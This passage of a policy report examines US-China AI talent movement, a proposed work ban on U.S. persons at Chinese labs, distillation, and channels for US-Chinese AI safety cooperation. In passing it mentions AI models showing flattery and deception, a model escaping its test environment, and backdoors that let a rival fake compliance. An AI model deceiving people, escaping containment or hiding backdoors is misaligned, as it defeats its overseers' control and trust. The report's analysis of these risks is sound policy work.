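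In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but the sample was so much smaller that the American-educated group in China may have been only a handful of people. The change from 46 to 30 could easily be chance. The data also may not yet reflect recent US visa limits, since many of the people in it chose their country years ago.

### How many people would a ban reach?

None of these datasets records citizenship or green cards, so any estimate of how many researchers are U.S. persons needs assumptions. Time spent in the United States is a clue, because a Chinese student on a visa rarely gets a green card during a degree, and Chinese-born applicants often wait years for one. Of DeepSeek's 356 authors, 13 had spent at least five years in the United States and another 67 had shorter ties. The table varies the share of each group who are U.S. persons and assumes that none of the other authors are.

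| | Share of the 13 long-stayers | Share of the other 67 | U.S. persons | Share of all 356 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 0% | 3 | 1% |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 10 | 3% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 20 | 6% |

The percentages are guesses, but the high estimate is hard to believe. Some of the authors who appear to have stayed a long time are probably other people with the same names, and people who move back to China permanently normally lose their green cards. A ban would probably apply to between three and ten of DeepSeek's authors.

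Labs differ mainly in how many of their staff trained at home. In the middle case, one in eight authors with US ties is a U.S. person (ten of 80). At that rate, the ban would reach about 30 people at a lab with 400 staff if 60% of them had studied or worked in the United States, 15 if 30% had, as at DeepSeek, and five if 10% had. A company founded by a returnee, such as Moonshot, may be closer to the top of this range. Labs should move towards the bottom as more students stay in China for their doctorates.

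About 10,500 NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in China. If 3% of them are U.S. persons, that makes about 300, many at universities, which a ban limited to companies wouldn't cover.

The largest group affected by a ban might be in the United States. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, employ AI researchers there, and anyone in the country is a U.S. person. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* shows how easily a count can miss them, because a researcher at Tencent's American office has the United States as a workplace and China only as the employer's home country. A ban would force these people to resign or leave the country. Those without citizenship or a green card could lawfully keep the same job in Beijing, so the ban might send researchers to China, the country it was meant to hold back.

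### Senior researchers who left American labs

KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* covers the best-known recent move, Yao Shunyu's from OpenAI to Tencent. Tencent made Yao, who had done influential work on AI agents, its chief AI scientist. Wu Yonghui, a Google veteran, had joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. A US ban would have applied to either man's work in China only if he was an American citizen or had kept a green card.

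Such moves attract attention because they are rare. CNN journalists McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who left US posts for full-time jobs at Chinese research institutions between the start of 2024 and late 2025. Just over half a dozen were AI experts. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites this count alongside a Washington Post total of about 850 departures since 2011. The Post's total averages nearly 60 a year, and CNN's count fewer than 50. The two outlets may have counted differently, but together their figures don't show departures speeding up. We can't learn much from either about moves to companies.

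The people who do leave can matter a lot. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of those companies, Moonshot, has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best available to download. An average would not show this, just as a count of engineers leaving a chip factory would not show that one of them was the only person who knew a procedure.

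The Chinese companies Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou, a video company, had booths at NeurIPS to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is one person's impression, but it would fit a younger generation that is less settled in America than the 100 researchers Carnegie followed.

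### Papers, open models, distillation and chips

A Chinese lab that loses its American staff can still learn from American AI in other ways.

| Channel | What the lab gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Judgement, habits and the memory of failed experiments | Chips and data |
| Published papers | Designs and results | Practice, and details the authors left out |
| Open-weight models | A working model to run, study and adapt | The data and methods behind it |
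| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's answers | A model of its own to train, and continued access to the stronger one |
| Chips | Computing power for training and experiments | People who can use them well |

Published papers have spread ideas between China and America in both directions. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The paper is the most cited of this century, according to a Nature finding reported by 凤凰网, and its central idea is now in almost every generative model. Kaiming He now works in America, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind, but anyone could read how ResNet worked before he moved there. Microsoft has co-written at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, and Meta at least 28, according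 to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek's V4 is an open-weight model, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted when it was released. Sharing models this way currently helps Americans at least as much as it helps China, because many US start-ups build products on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen.

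Distillation can transfer AI capability without any researcher changing jobs. A lab sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. These models gained much of R1's reasoning ability.

Before V4 came out, the White House's science office had accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory that named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called their distillation "industrial-scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American labs use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors.

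Sources disagree about how much China's AI progress depends on distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official called it Washington's main explanation for the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models, while two people who know Chinese developers said it was only one of several causes. All three may have had reasons to slant their answers, and none offered a measurement. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies close the accounts used for distillation.

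A lab that relies only on distillation cannot get far ahead of the model it copies, and it learns very little about how to train a large model from scratch. But distillation makes a work restriction less useful, because it gives a lab that has lost experienced people another way to improve its models while it trains their replacements.

Chips affect progress more directly. DeepSeek says that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 58 days with 2,000 chips, and would be 116 days with 1,000, however good the engineers were. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage slows learning as well as training. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States still has a major advantage in chips. If a Chinese lab is already waiting for chips, losing a few people may cause no extra delay.

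### Which know-how needs experienced people?

The usual example is a very large training run. Engineers divide the model among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one broken chip can stop all of them. Sometimes the model's error rate jumps, and engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy, skip some data or change a setting. A wrong choice can waste weeks of computing.

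Published accounts from Meta support the idea that training large models takes practice, but they also show how quickly a company can build what its engineers learn into software. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in about two months because of hardware failures, as well as manual interventions when training became unstable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama team, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a much larger cluster, but only three required significant manual work because automated systems handled the rest.

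DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy while training V3. A lab whose staff had mostly trained in China therefore seems to have mastered the skill of keeping a training run stable by the end of 2024. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a ban on Americans working for such labs, although DeepSeek had a strong incentive to present the run as smooth.

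Deciding what to try is harder to automate or write down. A lab tests ideas on small models and has to guess which will still work on a large one. People who have seen many of these guesses fail should guess better. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher at RSIS, the Singapore research school, who says that when fewer people move between the countries, "What stops moving is the tacit layer". Chinese AI firms seem to agree, since they are giving engineers shares to keep them, but high pay is indirect evidence that this knowledge matters. Nobody has run an experiment on AI researchers like the Lam Research game, in which veteran chip engineers needed about half as much money as juniors to make the same progress.

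AI systems can now supply part of this expertise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both answers.

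AI does much better when it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as flattery and deception in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

A lab that lost staff in 2026 could therefore hand much of the coding and testing to AI, but the loss of experienced researchers would hurt it most when it had to decide what to research. These tests used far less computing power than a frontier training run, so they are weak evidence of how well an AI system would manage one. They also used American models, and a Chinese lab may have to rely on weaker ones.

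### The case for a short delay

Supporters of a ban can accept that it would affect few people, because a small group does the most important work. DeepSeek named only 18 core contributors among the 194 people on its R1 paper, and only 31 people are authors on all seven of its main papers. The authors with US ties are also the most cited group.

In the earlier formula, the delay depends on how much critical know-how the departing staff hold. Suppose that U.S. persons are 3% of a lab's staff, that 80% of them quit, and that rebuilding all the lab's know-how would take 24 months. If U.S. persons also hold 3% of the critical know-how, the delay is 0.03 × 0.8 × 24 months, or about 17 days. If they hold 20%, it is nearly four months. Nobody outside the lab knows which figure is closer. For DeepSeek, the higher figure is less likely because at least ten of the 31 people who signed every paper have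 worked only in China.

Even a 17-day delay could matter if the leading countries are close. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that in May 2023 the best American model scored over 1,300 points on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, while the best Chinese model scored under 1,000. By March 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. With such a small lead, a government might use an extra month or two to test a dangerous capability or repair software before a rival has the same tool. But a ban can produce this delay only once, because after the lab trains replacements, it returns to its old speed and has no Americans left for another ban to remove.

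### Could a ban drive people to China?

The United States gains far more from the movement of AI researchers than China does. In Carnegie's sample, 2,145 more people had come to work in the United States than had left it, while China had lost 1,729 more than it had gained. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. On a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab, half came from China.

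At a 30-to-1 ratio, a ban that brought every American-educated researcher in China back to the United States would produce roughly no net gain if it also made one in 30 (3.3%) of the Chinese-educated researchers in America leave for China. Assuming that all the American-educated researchers would return is very optimistic, and ten of the 100 people whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left for China in six years without any such ban.

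The same data can support the calmer view that most established researchers don't leave easily, since the other 87 stayed through the China Initiative, long visa delays and a pandemic. A ban on working for Chinese labs wouldn't directly affect people who were happy at Google. The greater risk is with students, who could avoid the ban by never applying for a green card or never coming to America. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover researchers' view that visa limits and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained abroad.

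A narrower rule might keep more of the benefit. It could cover only people who had recently run frontier training at an American lab, last a year, and pay them for the wait. The United States places similar limits on former intelligence staff. The labs know who these people are, and AI changes a lot in a year. But most of the big American labs are in California, which doesn't enforce non-compete contracts, so the government would have to impose the wait itself. The government would also have little power over researchers on work visas, who stop being U.S. persons when they leave the country.

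## Records of contact between US and Chinese AI safety researchers

American and Chinese AI researchers meet and write papers together for many reasons, and only some of these contacts make either country safer. For example, a timely phone call about a model that has escaped its test environment might help prevent an accident, but a joint paper on recommending videos would not.

| Contact | How it could reduce risk | State in late 2026 |
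|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Spread methods for testing and controlling models | Continuing, but the best count of safety papers stops at 2022 |
| Expert dialogues | Let scientists agree on the dangers before officials negotiate | Active, but dependent on a few senior people |
| Conferences | Let researchers meet and judge each other's work | Open, after a dispute over sanctions in March |
| Staff exchanges | Pass on tacit knowledge about running safety tests | No announced programme between the two governments' AI institutes |
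| Incident reporting | Helps a government tell an accident from an attack | Agreed in September, with few published details |
| Government talks | Set shared limits and keep officials in touch | Resumed in September after more than two years |

### Expert dialogues

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists draft joint statements. It first met in Oxford in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth meeting, where participants called on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended with two Chinese founding members, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

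The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a separate dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says the dialogue is based on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other.

Many of these contacts depend on the same few people. Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute, along with the policy scholar Xue Lan and the scientist Zeng Yi, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Xue also spoke at a public meeting there in April 2026. If China stopped three or four such people from travelling, the dialogues would lose much of their influence in Beijing, though the number of contacts would barely change.

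It is hard to tell how much the dialogues achieve. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that the dialogues build agreement among experts, which can later support official talks. That may have happened in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings group had by then discussed military AI for years, but public records do not show that it influenced either president.

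### The government channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings called a mismatch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel lapsed when the US administration changed, mainly because of how the channel was staffed.

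President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). A few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

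The US and Chinese sides planned their next exchange for November. That month, Bessent said he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. By early December it was still unclear whether the dialogue itself had taken place.

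The incident channel may not work yet either. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither the channel's staffing nor the steps after an alert were public. An official who receives a warning needs to know who sent it and whether to believe it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments therefore need to talk regularly before an emergency. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

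Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, welcomed the new talks. The Chinese version of the article, from the Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the main obstacle political and advises both governments not to add sanctions or technology restrictions before they meet. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting went ahead. Government talks can therefore survive at least some new restrictions, but individual researchers may be easier to discourage because they could face prosecution for a mistake.

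### How many safety papers do Americans and Chinese write together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined the countries of US researchers' co-authors on AI safety papers. China passed Britain in 2017 to become the most common foreign partner and stayed ahead through 2022. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

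The count includes a paper once for every foreign country represented among its authors, so a paper by an American, a Chinese and a British researcher counts once for China and once for Britain. Each author's country is where their organisation is located, so a Chinese student at Stanford counts as American. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the series ends almost exactly when the October 2022 rule began and cannot show what happened to joint safety research afterwards.

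Counts of AI papers in general cover more years. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) analysed 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021. The share of American papers with a Chinese co-author was rising, while the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author had fallen slightly since 2017. This can happen if China's output grows faster. Suppose each country publishes 100 papers, 20 of them joint. Later the United States still publishes 100 but China publishes 300, and the number of joint papers rises to 30. The joint share has then risen from 20% to 30% for the United States and fallen from 20% to 10% for China.

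*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that international collaboration fell as a share of machine-learning research from 2020 to 2024, and linked the decline to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cited Stanford's AI Index, which found that joint US-Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The slowdown had therefore begun before the chip rule. Safety papers are a small part of AI research and might have followed a different trend.

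### Visas, the pandemic and other causes

Several other events reduced contact in the same years:

- The pandemic closed China's borders to most visitors from March 2020 until January 2023.
- Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to universities that it believes support China's military.
- Sanctions and the Entity List made American universities wary of particular Chinese institutions.
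- The China Initiative frightened many scientists of Chinese descent, and measurably weakened some collaborations.

The reopening of China's borders could hide any harm from the chip rule. The rule took effect in October 2022, three months before the borders reopened and a year before the first IDAIS meeting. Anyone who only counted face-to-face meetings before and after the rule might conclude that it had increased them.

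A better test would compare researchers outside the United States, where the rule still applies to American citizens. An American and a British researcher at the same laboratory in Oxford face the same general hostility between Washington and Beijing, and a visa refusal for a Chinese colleague affects them both, but only the American is a U.S. person subject to the rule. If the American stopped writing papers with Chinese colleagues after October 2022 and the British researcher did not, fear of the rule would be a likely reason. Researchers could make this comparison with publication records, though they would need to know each author's citizenship.

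The direct effect on AI safety research should be close to zero, because the chip notice does not cover this work. Any harm would come mainly from over-compliance or from the small area of safety research that deals with chips.

### The NeurIPS dispute and travel to conferences

In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a government search tool. The policy appeared to exclude Huawei and SMIC, among others, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

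The rule was a mistake because, as The Transmitter explained, the tool covered more kinds of restriction than NeurIPS had to follow. For example, Huawei and SMIC are on a Treasury list that limits investment in their securities, not peer review of their papers. NeurIPS apologises on its website and blames a misunderstanding between the conference's foundation and its lawyers (*The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2026).

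Chinese organisations had reacted within days. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). It is unclear whether the association reversed these decisions after the apology.

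The documented harm is the resignations and the loss of one source of travel money. NeurIPS is not known to have rejected any paper under the mistaken rule, which it withdrew well before its usual May deadline. A Peking University researcher is still one of its tutorial chairs. Attendance figures are not yet available because the main meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. There will also be smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, and Chinese researchers can attend in Sydney or Paris without an American visa.

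Public reports do not appear to name any AI safety researcher who missed a meeting in 2025 or 2026 because of Chinese travel approval rules. The nearest case is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. However, he is not a safety researcher, and he may not have wanted to go.

Yao and Zhang's presence in London shows that some senior academics can still travel. Staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are more likely to need approval under the system Bloomberg described, and they know the most about how Chinese frontier models behave in testing. Refusals could go unnoticed, because a researcher who cannot get permission may decline an invitation by claiming to be busy.

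### What the law allows and what researchers believe

Section 744.6 excludes published information and fundamental research. The export rules define fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and which they have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. An American may therefore coauthor a paper with a Tsinghua colleague about detecting lying in an open-weight model. They can discuss unfinished results by video call if they intend to publish them.

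Private meetings are less simple. If an engineer at an American lab tells a closed workshop how the company catches misbehaving AI agents, using methods it plans to keep secret, the talk is not fundamental research. It may still not need a licence, because most AI safety methods are probably not on any list of controlled technology, but the engineer would need a lawyer to check. Research on secure chips is riskier because advanced chip designs are often controlled.

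Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on whether they know these rules, but mistakes by large organisations suggest that many do not. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes many computing journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US government added the company to the Entity List. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. NeurIPS made a similar mistake seven years later, despite having lawyers. A junior researcher without legal help has even more reason to decline an invitation from Beijing.

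The IDAIS meetings and the joint papers show that other researchers do use the freedom they have. But these are often famous professors whose careers would survive questions from a university's compliance office. In the survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 65% worried about collaborating with China. BIS could probably reduce this fear with little effort by publishing answers about safety research, as it did about clerical staff at chip companies in October 2022.

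### How US and Russian weapons laboratories worked together

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together before the Cold War was over. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's underground nuclear tests. The experiment helped the two countries agree on how to verify limits on test size, and it brought together weapons designers who had spent their careers competing.

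The collapse of the Soviet Union made the contact more urgent. In late 1991 the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the heads of the American weapons laboratories how to keep Soviet scientists from selling their skills, and they suggested asking the Russians. In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors then travelled to the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, welcomed them to Sarov.

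In 1993 scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov started with physics experiments, using explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields, a subject on which both labs had done advanced work. The experiments gave them a reason to visit each other's sites and learn whom to trust. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed Los Alamos, later edited a history of the cooperation, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), in which many participants credit these early projects with making the security work possible.

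That work was needed because Soviet security had relied on guards, fences and fear of the secret police, and many plants kept poor records of their plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. From 1994 the laboratories jointly installed radiation detectors at exits, better locks and seals, and computerised inventories. The programme eventually improved security at more than 200 buildings that held nuclear material, and at dozens of warhead storage sites.

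Nobody can count the thefts this prevented. But a detector at the door would probably have caught the engineer in Podolsk, so the equipment fixed a problem that had already led to a theft. Russian staff also had to maintain the equipment and use it properly, which they learned to do partly by working beside Americans.

Cooperation between the US and Russia on nuclear security declined for political reasons. Russia's security services restricted foreigners' access in the 2000s, and the main legal agreement expired in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US suspended much of the remaining work. Late that year, Russia said it would accept no more American help with security at most of its nuclear sites. In 2016 it suspended an agreement on joint nuclear research.

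The precedent of US-Russian nuclear cooperation supports contact between experts who hold dangerous knowledge, provided their governments agree on the subject. It is a weaker guide to how much information could leak through such contact. Russia already had thousands of working warheads, so a hint from an American designer would have changed little. Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones, and a hint about training could save them months. Russia also needed money for security equipment in 1994, while China does not need American money to test its AI models.

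### Do safety exchanges leak capability?

The argument against exchanges is that safety research often makes AI systems more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn erratic text generators into popular chatbots. A Chinese lab that learned such a method at a safety workshop would also gain a better product.

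However, researchers published that method, so Chinese labs could read about it without meeting anyone. Banning workshops would protect only what the papers leave out. That unpublished knowledge could still matter, as with Collins's lasers, because someone who has trained models this way knows which problems to expect. The review of the Long March crash likewise gave safety advice that had military value.

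Bucknall and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the topic. They ask whether cooperation would:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere
- help a rival catch up
- expose other sensitive information
- give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They conclude that rivals can work together more easily on protocols (agreed procedures) and verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Siddiqui and one other author work at the Safe AI Forum, which co-hosts IDAIS, and Bengio is also an author, so the team had some stake in such dialogue.

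The ratings below apply the paper's four questions to two topics. One is a protocol, a common standard for reporting AI incidents. The other is a form of verification, checking how much computing power a data centre has used to train a model. The ratings are rough judgements that build on the paper's discussion.

| Risk | Incident reporting | Checking computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Very low, since a standard mostly writes down known practice | Low, since measuring a training run does not improve the model |
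| Helping a rival catch up | Low if reports describe the harm, higher if they explain the technique behind it | Moderate if engineers must discuss how advanced chips work |
| Exposing sensitive information | Moderate, since a report could reveal an unreleased model | High if inspectors see the hardware and security systems |
| Giving a rival a chance to do harm | Low, though a government could send misleading reports | Moderate, since a hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |

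Incident reporting supports the paper's conclusion. Checking computing power fits it less well, because it could expose a good deal even though it belongs to an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier. They recognise these dangers and suggest remedies such as developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Still, how much detail the two sides exchange seems to matter more than the area it belongs to.

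The same is true of evaluations. Testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals little, while testing its hacking ability may require secrets about a country's networks. Testers also look for ways to bring out a model's full ability, which developers can then use to improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its test scores, and developers then built the instruction into some products. The testing practices Bessent hopes to exchange with China are therefore in one of the harder areas. The two governments could limit the risk by discussing when companies should test a model and who approves its release, while keeping their hacking tests private.

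Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk topic might be useless. Incident reporting is promising for both risk and usefulness, because neither country can learn about an accident inside the other's labs from published papers. A government that restricts its experts' work could exempt such topics by name and state how much detail those experts may share. The United States and Russia did something similar in December 1994, when they signed an agreement that let their weapons scientists exchange unclassified information on keeping warheads safe and secure.
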